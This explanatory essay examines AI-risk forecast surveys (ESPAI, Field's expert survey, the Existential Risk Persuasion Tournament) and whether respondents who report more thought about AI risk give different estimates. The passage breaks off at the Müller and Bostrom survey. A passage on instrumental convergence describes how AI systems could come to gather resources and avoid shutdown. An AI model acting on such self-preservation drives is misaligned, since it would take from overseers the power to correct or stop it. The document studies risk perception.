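# Do people who have thought more about AI risk give different forecasts, and should their answers count for more?

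## What do surveys measure when they ask how much someone has thought about AI risk?

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates, usually probabilities, of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past frequencies. Most forecasts are therefore people's judgments, and they vary widely. In a survey of AI researchers from December 2024, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%, but a quarter put it at 1% or lower and another quarter at 25% or higher. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, asks what non-experts should do with numbers like these. Non-experts can usually trust experts who agree, but these experts disagree, so non-experts have to decide whom to listen to.

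One approach is to give the most weight to people who have thought seriously about AI risk. Most AI researchers build and study systems, and someone can be very good at that without having considered what would happen if machines outperformed people at everything. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape the technology's course. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of ways to forecast AI with broadly human-level abilities, says that researchers have direct knowledge of technical progress, but that surveys may over-represent those who are optimistic about their field's potential. To identify respondents who have thought seriously about AI risk, surveys mostly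 rely on what respondents report about themselves.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Much of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues, at first the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and from 2023 also three more conferences and a journal. In 2023 their invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 researchers (15%) responded. AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that this round had 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, and that 1,580 replies remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

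Researchers qualify for an invitation to the survey by publishing a paper, and nobody checks whether they know anything about AI risk. The invitation is deliberately vague. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the 2023 letter gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents $50 or an equivalent so that people with no special interest in the subject would answer too. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

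Several questions are about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

Every respondent then assumes that HLMI will exist at some point and divides 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the full labels in the journal version of the 2023 paper, published in 2025 under the same title: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad", and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In 2023, the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

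A separate question asks about extinction more directly, and each respondent sees one of three wordings at random. The general wording asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second narrows the cause to human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third adds a 100-year limit to the general wording. The 2023 medians were 5% for the general wording, 10% for loss of control and 5% for the 100-year limit. Portfolio reports that the median for the general wording had risen to 10% by the 2024 round. Only the five-outcome question tells respondents to assume that HLMI arrives. The extinction questions leave respondents to judge whether it will, and they count permanent disempowerment alongside extinction, so figures from different questions are not interchangeable.

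AI Impacts also asks respondents about their own history with the subject. Two questions open with the same words, "How much thought have you given in the past to". One of them continues "when HLMI (or something similar) will be developed?" and the other "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines?" For the question on social impacts, AI Impacts gives the five possible answers, each with a phrase to show what it means:

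| Step | Answer | Example phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." |
| 2 | A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
| 3 | A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
| 4 | A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" |
| 5 | A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the timing of HLMI, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts. Grace and colleagues report these shares as a check on who responded, reasoning that far more people would have chosen the top answer if enthusiasts and activists had taken part in large numbers. When they compare forecasts by amount of thought, however, they combine "a lot" with "a great deal" and compare that group with the people who chose the two lowest options. Their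 "high-thought" group is therefore much broader than the 10.3% who answered "a great deal" about the social impacts.

### What the measures miss

The example phrases define the scale more precisely than bare labels would, but they do not all describe the same thing. The lower steps concern memory, conversation and reading. Step 4 is about having formed a view, which can take an afternoon or more than ten years. Step 5 is about interest, which reflects people's motives as well as the time they have spent. A researcher who is frightened of the technology has reason to choose it, as does one who finds the debate exasperating and argues about it every week.

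"A lot" also doesn't refer to a fixed amount of thought. Suppose that two researchers have each spent twenty hours thinking about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. One works at a company where colleagues discuss little else, and answers "a little". The other works in a department where nobody raises the subject, and answers "a lot". Both are answering honestly, but they are comparing themselves with different peers. Even a count of hours would not show how they spent the time. One might have read the same argument in different essays while the other worked through objections. Someone who has read only people who are worried about AI could also give the same answer as someone who has read only their critics.

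Readers also treat the question as narrower than it is. It asked about social impacts, but even Grace and colleagues at one point describe the high-thought group as people who had thought more "about AI risks". Someone who has thought for years about wages in an automated economy could truthfully answer "a great deal" without ever having considered extinction.

Self-rated expertise replaces time with competence: a respondent rates their own knowledge of the subject of a forecast, say from 1 to 5. This comes closer to what a reader wants to know, since people can spend years on a subject and learn little. It is also easier to get wrong, because a person needs some knowledge of a field to see how much of it they lack. There is an ambiguity too about which expertise counts. On the question whether AI will cause extinction, a leading researcher in machine translation might rate herself 5 as an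 expert on AI or 1 as an expert on extinction. (Whether high self-ratings go with accurate forecasts is a separate matter, and one for evidence.)

A familiarity test relies less on respondents' own judgement of how much they have thought. The organisers name a concept, such as the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend), and ask whether the respondent has heard of it or can explain it. Recognising a term requires little knowledge, and people sometimes claim to recognise terms they do not know. Asking for an explanation is a stronger test, but someone then has to mark the answers. People worried about AI risk coined much of its vocabulary, so a test that uses their terms partly measures exposure to their writing. A critic who has thought hard about AI risk in other terms could fail it. ESPAI's organisers summarise the computer scientist Stuart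 Russell's account of the alignment problem and then ask respondents how important and how hard the problem is, but they do not test familiarity with it.

Other people can check outward signs such as publications, citations, seniority or employer, but these usually measure something other than thought about AI risk. A NeurIPS paper is good evidence of skill in machine learning and almost no evidence of thought about catastrophe. Selecting people by such signs also leaves some out. According to Portfolio, ESPAI's organisers think their 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. These researchers may well have the closest view of the newest systems.

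A researcher's employer can indicate access to information, a financial stake or like-minded colleagues, and it is hard to tell which of these explains a difference of opinion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth scenarios than staff at the leading companies. Either group could claim to be better informed. Grace and colleagues found that seniority, by contrast, had little effect on the probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome.

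Attending an event on AI risk is also an outward sign of having thought about it, and probably the sign most closely tied to opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general extinction question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come, and partly to differences in wording, answer format and date. Attendance alone doesn't show that someone knows more about the subject.

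### Filters, weights and log-odds

Whichever measure a reader settles on, there are two ways to use it. A filter keeps only the forecasts of people above some level and discards the rest. A weighting keeps everyone but lets some answers count for more. One formula covers both:

P = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here p₁ is the first person's forecast, w₁ is its weight, and P is the combined forecast. Equal weights give the ordinary average. A filter gives each forecast a weight of either 1 or 0.

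This example uses five invented respondents, one on each step of the thought scale. The filter keeps only those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal", and the weighting uses each respondent's step number as their weight.

| Respondent | Thought | Forecast | Equal weights | Filter | Weight by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very little | 2% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | A little | 5% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | A moderate amount | 5% | 1 | 0 | 3 |
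| D | A lot | 10% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E | A great deal | 30% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Combined** | | | **10.4%** | **20%** | **14.5%** |

The same five opinions give results from 10.4% to 20%, depending on the method used to combine them, because the people in the example who have thought more are also more worried. If the forecasts ran the other way, with A at 30% and E at 2%, the filter would give 3.5% and the weighting 6.3%.

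The filter also discards information. Keeping only the respondents to the 2023 survey who answered "a great deal" about social impacts would have left roughly 10% of the sample. The extinction question with the 100-year limit had 655 answers, so the filtered median would have been based on fewer than 70 people. Using step numbers as weights avoids that loss, but the weights are arbitrary because nothing in the answers shows that someone on step 4 deserves twice the weight of someone on step 2.

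The difference between 0.1% and 1% barely affects an average of percentages, though one forecaster thinks the catastrophe about ten times as likely as the other does. Hanania describes a 2022 chart of expert extinction forecasts that range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly along a logarithmic scale. Analysts therefore often convert probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). For a forecast of 5%, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and the log-odds are −2.94. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero, and anything less likely has negative log-odds. On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 1% to about 9%. Converting the five forecasts in the table to log-odds, averaging them and converting back gives 7.1% instead of 10.4%, because E's 30% no longer dominates the average.

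These calculations assume there is a reason to give more weight to people who have thought more about AI risk. That reason is contentious because ESPAI respondents who report more thought tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues give two interpretations of this link and do not choose between them. Thinking about a subject presumably improves a person's predictions about it, so the more worried group may be the better guide. But people who are already concerned have more reason to think about the subject, so the link may only reflect who chose to think about it.

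## Do respondents who report more thought give different answers?

Most of the evidence that respondents who report more thought are more worried comes from a short appendix about one round of ESPAI. In the January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared their high-thought group with respondents who reported little thought. The high-thought group gave somewhat higher probabilities on the extinction question. The preprint reports a much larger difference on the five-outcome question, but the numbers behind it contradict other results from the same survey.

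### The extinction estimates

The median extinction estimate was 9% in the high-thought group and 5% in the low-thought group. Grace and colleagues report this result without group sizes, a margin of error or a significance test. They don't say whether they pooled the three wordings of the extinction question, though pooling would do little harm because the organisers assigned the wordings at random. They also don't say whether they grouped people by how much they had thought about the timing of HLMI or about its social impacts.

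A rise in the median from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the odds, from about 0.053 to 0.099. But the median is an awkward measure here because respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in their answers can move it a lot. In the whole sample, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general wording, and the median was 5%. On the wording about losing control of AI, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. A difference of four percentage points in the share giving at least 10% was enough to double the median. At most 3% of the answers to the general wording can have fallen between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps across that gap once about half of the respondents give 10% or more.

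The published figures also limit how large the difference between the groups can be. The high-thought group's median was 9%, so no more than half of that group gave 10% or more. Across the three wordings together, about 47% of all respondents did so. The group sizes in the same appendix make the high-thought group about 41% of the sample. If half of that group gave 10% or more, then about 44% of everyone else must have done so too. The share giving 10% or more was therefore at most about six percentage points higher in the high-thought group than among everyone else, assuming that the 9% median covers all three wordings. Sampling error on a difference between groups of these sizes is roughly four points either way, so chance could account for a good part of such a gap. "Everyone else" includes people who reported a moderate amount of thought, so the gap with the low-thought group alone may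 have been larger.

### How much the groups overlap

Individual respondents' answers differ far more than the two groups' medians do. Grace and colleagues publish the spread of extinction answers only for the whole sample, not for each thought group. On the general wording, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) was 19 points. The four-point gap between the medians is about a fifth of that range.

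The comparison is similar in log-odds. Quartiles of 1% and 20%, which would produce a 19-point range, are 3.2 apart in log-odds. The medians of 5% and 9% are 0.63 apart, again about a fifth. If the answers in each group followed a bell curve with quartiles 3.2 apart on the log-odds scale, and one person were picked at random from each group, the high-thought person would give the higher estimate about 57% of the time. This is an illustration, not a survey result, but it suggests that a respondent's reported amount of thought is a poor guide to their answer.

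Earlier rounds had a similarly wide spread. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share who thought an extremely bad outcome at least 50% likely rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, while the median estimate stayed at 5%.

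The median probability of extinction differed slightly more between two wordings of the question than between respondents who reported more and less thought. Extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet in 2022 its median was 10%, against 5% for the general wording. AI Impacts suggested that this was due either to chance, since different people answered each version, or to the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge a specific story more likely because it fits what people already imagine. Only 149 and 162 people had answered the two versions. In 2023, 1,321 and 661 people did, and the medians were again 5% and 10%, which makes chance a weaker explanation. If a change of wording that shouldn't raise the median can add five points to it, a four-point gap between two groups doesn't show a deep difference of opinion.

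The general-wording median rose by a similar amount between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, from 5% to 10%. Portfolio reports that the mean in the 2024 round was 18.3%, up from 16.2% a year earlier, and that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across the three wordings. Here too, the median doubled although the underlying answers had moved only modestly. These figures cover all respondents, as do AI Impacts' 2022 figures, so we can't tell from them whether people who had thought more moved further than the rest. The 9% and 5% come from the 2023 round alone.

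### The table with 71% and 34%

A different part of the appendix appears to show a strong link. Grace and colleagues counted how many people in each thought group gave a probability of more than 10% to the best and to the worst of the five outcomes. In the high-thought group (1,113 people), 71% did so for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of the low-thought group (621 people). For an extremely good outcome, 41% of the high-thought group and 68% of the low-thought group did so. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most people who had thought hard about smarter-than-human machines saw a serious chance of disaster, and that most people who hadn't did not.

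The next table in the same appendix gives the median probability for each outcome, and these medians are inconsistent with the percentages. The median for an extremely bad outcome is 5% in both groups, so at least half of each group answered 5% or less. But if 71% of the high-thought group answered more than 10%, at most 29% can have answered 5% or less. The medians for an extremely good outcome are also inconsistent with the percentages.

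| Outcome | Group | Share giving it more than 10% | Published median | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | More thought | 71% | 5% | No |
| Extremely bad | Less thought | 34% | 5% | Yes |
| Extremely good | More thought | 41% | 15% | No |
| Extremely good | Less thought | 68% | 10% | Only if "more than 10%" means "10% or more" |

The looser reading in the last row is possible, because elsewhere the paper uses "greater than 10%" for a share that includes people who answered exactly 10%. That reading removes only one of the three contradictions.

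The two tables might describe different groups. Respondents answered separate questions about how much they had thought about the timing of HLMI and about its social impacts, but the medians table labels its groups only as having thought more or less. If the authors sorted people by one question for the percentages and by the other for the medians, the tables would not have to agree exactly. The size of the gap would still be surprising, because the two questions are closely related.

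Even without the medians, the percentages don't fit the results for the full sample. Of the 2,704 people who answered the five-outcome question, 38%, or about 1,027, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. According to the percentages, 790 of them were in the high-thought group (71% of 1,113) and 211 were in the low-thought group (34% of 621). That leaves about 26 among the remaining 970 respondents, most of whom presumably reported a moderate amount of thought. Fewer than 3% of these respondents would then have given an extremely bad outcome at least 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less and 71% of those who had thought more, which is hard to believe. The mismatch is probably even larger, because the 1,027 includes people who answered exactly 10%, whom the percentages are supposed to exclude.

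The table would still be inconsistent after correcting for the most natural mistakes, swapped percentages or swapped group sizes. If the percentages were in the wrong columns, switching them would make the figures for an extremely good outcome agree with the medians, since 68% above 10% fits a median of 15%, and 41% above 10% fits a median of 10%. But then 71% of the low-thought group would have given an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, which is impossible with a median of 5%. If only the group sizes were in the wrong columns, the two groups would account for 819 people instead of 1,001, leaving about 208 from the 970 people in between. That is 21%, still lower than in either of the other groups, and the percentages would still conflict with the medians.

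Grace and colleagues did not correct the table in the journal version of October 2025, which has the same percentages, group sizes and medians as the preprint. They don't mention the contradiction between the tables in either version, and its cause is unknown. They did correct other errors. For example, the preprint says that all but four of 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, but lists six exceptions, and the journal version changes "four" to "six". They have posted the anonymised responses, so anyone with access to them could recount the groups.

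Until somebody does, the medians deserve more trust than the percentages, because they are compatible with the results for the whole sample. They also give a different picture of people who have thought more:

| Outcome of HLMI | Median, more thought | Median, less thought |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 12% |
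| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

On these numbers, the high-thought group is more hopeful about the best outcome, and its median probability for the worst outcome is no higher. More thought could still be linked to more worry. So many people answer 5% that two groups could easily have the same median even if 30% of one and 45% of the other give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. But if both tables describe the same people, the medians rule out a difference as large as the one between 34% and 71%.

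In both versions, Grace and colleagues caution beside the percentages that the cause of the pattern is hard to interpret, because "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned". They are less careful when they discuss how reliable the forecasts are. They cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the form of the question. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers might react the same way, in which case their answers would be far too high. Grace and colleagues reply in the preprint that people who have thought more about AI risks seem to give higher numbers, so further examples are unlikely to make them give radically lower ones, and they refer readers to the percentages.

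In the journal version, Grace and colleagues add that people who have thought more have had more practice reasoning about low-probability events. The survey didn't measure that, since it asked only how much respondents had thought about social impacts in general. The reply also works only if there is reliable evidence that the high-thought group gives higher numbers. The extinction medians of 9% and 5% are some evidence of this, but much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

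### Risk and timing

How soon someone expects HLMI doesn't determine whether they expect it to go well. Grace and colleagues break down forecasts of when HLMI will be feasible by region of undergraduate study, years in the field and number of citations, but not by amount of thought, so their papers don't show whether people who have thought more expect HLMI sooner.

This gap in the evidence affects how to read the extinction estimates. Leaving aside catastrophes from less advanced AI, an answer to the extinction question combines two judgements:

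P(extinction from AI) ≈ P(HLMI arrives) × P(extinction if HLMI arrives)

Two people can agree that HLMI, if it arrives, has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still give different answers to the extinction question. If one is 90% sure that HLMI will arrive and the other is 50% sure, their answers will be 9% and 5%.

The five-outcome question removes this ambiguity because respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist. On that question, the medians for the worst outcome were the same in both thought groups. So people who have thought more may mainly be more confident that very capable AI is coming, and only slightly more worried, if at all, about what it would do. The evidence for this is weak, because the two questions describe the bad outcome differently and groups with equal medians can still differ. A breakdown of HLMI dates by amount of thought would help settle this, and it should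 be possible to produce one from the existing data.

Expectations about timing and risk did not consistently move together between survey rounds. Grace and colleagues report that from 2022 to 2023, the date by which respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible moved earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The 2023 survey covered more publication venues, but respondents from the two original conferences had views very similar to those of the full sample. In the next round, the HLMI date moved earlier again, to 2042 according to Portfolio, but the median probability of extinction rose. Timelines can't be used to measure worry, since they shortened both when worry fell and when it rose.

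### Seniority, citations and region

If thinking about AI risk were simply something that accumulates over a career in AI, senior researchers should look like the high-thought group. They don't. Grace and colleagues report what share of each seniority group gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%:

| Group | Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
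| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

The groups overlap, since everyone with 10,000 citations also has 1,000. The authors conclude that seniority has little effect, which is fair for citations and PhD dates. The decline with time in the field is steadier, and people with at least 20 years in their field are nearly ten percentage points below the whole sample. The table doesn't give group sizes, so it is unclear how much of that decline is chance. Extinction estimates, by contrast, rise with amount of thought, so if the high-thought group were mostly veterans, we would expect its estimates to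 be lower.

Seniority, measured by citation count or time in the field, also had no significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. But those comparisons split just over 200 people into four groups of 36 to 65, so they could have detected only a large difference.

Region of undergraduate study made a clearer difference than seniority did. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median extinction estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Employment in industry or academia, by contrast, made no difference to the extinction median. Grace and colleagues publish enough to set the main groups side by side:

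| Group | Extinction question, median | Extremely good outcome, median | Extremely bad outcome, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| More thought | 9% | 15% | 5% |
| Less thought | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Studied in Asia | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Studied in North America | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Industry | 5% | 12.75% | 5% |
| Academia | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Respondents who had studied in Asia answered much like the high-thought group. Both groups had higher medians than everyone else on the extinction question and for an extremely good outcome, and the same median for an extremely bad one. The Asian-educated respondents also expected HLMI earlier, which fits the idea that a group's extinction estimates can be higher because it is more confident that HLMI is coming.

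The resemblance also raises the possibility that some of the difference between 9% and 5% is regional. Respondents who studied in Asia made up almost two-fifths of those whose region appears in the breakdown of HLMI dates. If they were more likely than others to report a lot of thought, region would account for some of the difference. They might report more thought because they work in places where people talk about HLMI more, or because they read the steps of the thought scale differently. Checking this would require comparing people who reported more and less thought within each region, and Grace and colleagues have not published that comparison.

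## Do people who know the arguments, or work on the risk, differ from other experts?

Asking people about particular ideas is a better way to learn which arguments they know than asking how much they have thought about AI risk. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain concepts from AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts who knew the concepts better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Other surveys compare people by occupation and find wider gaps, but those who choose to work on AI risk usually already think it matters.

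### How well experts know the concepts

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students and some 20 LinkedIn contacts. He found most of his safety researchers through ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship where he was a fellow at the time.

Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-step scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". They were not asked to explain any of the concepts, so these are still self-ratings, though narrower than ESPAI's.

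| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals giving AI systems reason to pursue the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
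| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple statistical method for predicting categories | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Graphs that represent how many variables depend on one another | 41% |

Of the four safety concepts, instrumental convergence is the most directly relevant to catastrophe. A system built to prove theorems and one built to run a warehouse have different goals, but both could do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Both would therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody had given them a drive to survive.

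Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. In total, 37% knew at least a little about it. Some of the remaining 63% had heard of it but knew no more than that, so the share who had heard of it must be above 37%.

### The link between familiarity and concern

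To measure concern, Field asked respondents to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with nine statements based on objections and arguments from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreement that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". This correlation is weak, although Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong in his conclusion. Familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

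Some of his other comparisons are based on very few people. Among respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23 people (21% of the 111 respondents) knew the concept that well, so the gap would have closed if two or three of them had answered differently. The result for scalable oversight is firmer. Of those who knew that concept, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

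Safety researchers may also account for much of the overall correlation. Field's occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, including eight safety researchers. The safety researchers' average answers to the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. They agreed much less than other respondents that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

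The correlation that such a group would produce by itself, with no link at all between familiarity and concern among everyone else, is

r = p(1 − p) × Δx × Δy / (sₓ × sᵧ)

Here p is the group's share of the sample, Δx and Δy are the differences between its average familiarity and agreement and everyone else's, and sₓ and sᵧ are the standard deviations of the two answers across the whole sample. Seven of the 86 people were safety researchers, so p is about 0.08, and the published averages give Δy of about −1.7 and sᵧ of about 1.2. Field shows familiarity by occupation only in a chart, so the other two values are guesses. They assume that safety researchers averaged 3.5 on his scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The formula then gives about −0.18, which is most of the −0.23 correlation that he found. His paper doesn't report the correlation without the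 safety researchers.

Field also describes two clusters of opinion. People in the first regard AI as a controllable tool. They think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second regard AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who knew the safety concepts leaned towards the second view.

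But Field's clusters don't show that experts divide into two camps. Field found the clusters by looking at which statements correlated, and a smooth spread of opinion between the two views would produce the same correlations. At least 20% of respondents must also have agreed with a statement from each view, since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

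### Knowledge or membership

Familiarity with a term can be a poor measure of what someone knows, as the machine learning concepts in the table show. For example, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, but anyone who trains a neural network to reduce its average error on a set of examples is doing it. Something similar seems to be true of instrumental convergence. While 21% knew the term at least fairly well, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, so many evidently accept something close to the idea without knowing its name.

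Familiarity with AI safety concepts can also reflect membership in the AI safety community. People may learn what coherent extrapolated volition means through an AI safety fellowship, and those who think the whole subject is misguided are unlikely to apply for one. Field didn't ask about any concept coined by critics of AI risk, so his survey can't show whether people who know the critics' arguments tend to be less concerned. The more concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts.

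Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. In a small test of this in his survey, respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes, so the result is only weak evidence against Field's suggestion.

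### People who work on AI safety

Surveys with more safety researchers than Field's confirm that they are worried, but their estimates depend heavily on the question. In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was a 20% chance that too little technical safety research would cause the same loss.

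A future can be much less valuable than it might have been even if nobody dies. One respondent pointed out that the wording could cover a future far better than the present. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes another survey, by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, which asked people in AI safety and governance about AI-related catastrophe. The median answer was about 10%, and answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The two surveys went to similar people, but their medians differ by a factor of three.

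The organiser of the 2021 survey had overestimated how worried his colleagues were. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like his survey question about too little safety research. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategic research, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%.

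A more recent survey covered people due to attend a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). In February 2026, 59 of them gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with the middle half of answers between 14% and 50%. ESPAI's similar general extinction question had a median of 10% in its 2024 round, but the comparison is rough because the summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics.

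### Specialists and superforecasters

Unlike these three surveys, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included a comparison group. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answer the same questions about threats to humanity. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in nuclear risk, 12 in biological risk and 15 who studied existential risks in general. Forecasting closed a month before the release of ChatGPT.

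The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among nuclear and biological experts, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among general existential-risk experts. Answers varied enormously within these groups. Most of the AI experts' answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty, and the highest superforecaster answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

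Sampling error can explain some of the gaps between the medians but probably not the largest one. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the median was about twice the lower end among superforecasters, three times among the specialists and five times among the general existential-risk experts. If the uncertainty about AI was similar, chance is unlikely to explain the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The three expert medians are too close together to rank, especially with so few people in each group.

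If specialist knowledge of AI were what raised people's estimates, the AI experts' median should be well above those of the nuclear and biological experts, but those medians are close. Experts in this tournament also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for both AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Arguments specific to AI therefore can't be the whole explanation for the gap between experts and superforecasters.

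Among the experts, 44% said they had worked directly on existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a priority (42% compared with 9%). The people who had worked on the risk may largely have been the same ones who had attended meetups.

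Expectations about timing account for part of the gap. When superforecasters answered again assuming that AI with roughly human-level or economically transformative abilities arrives by 2070, their median more than quadrupled to about 1%, still below the 3% that AI experts gave without that assumption. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the gap doesn't show that the more accurate forecasters were less worried.

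### Conference audiences and highly cited researchers

An older survey found a similar divide within AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about HLMI, which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and included a five-outcome question like ESPAI's. The figures for the outcomes are means, and those for superintelligence are medians.

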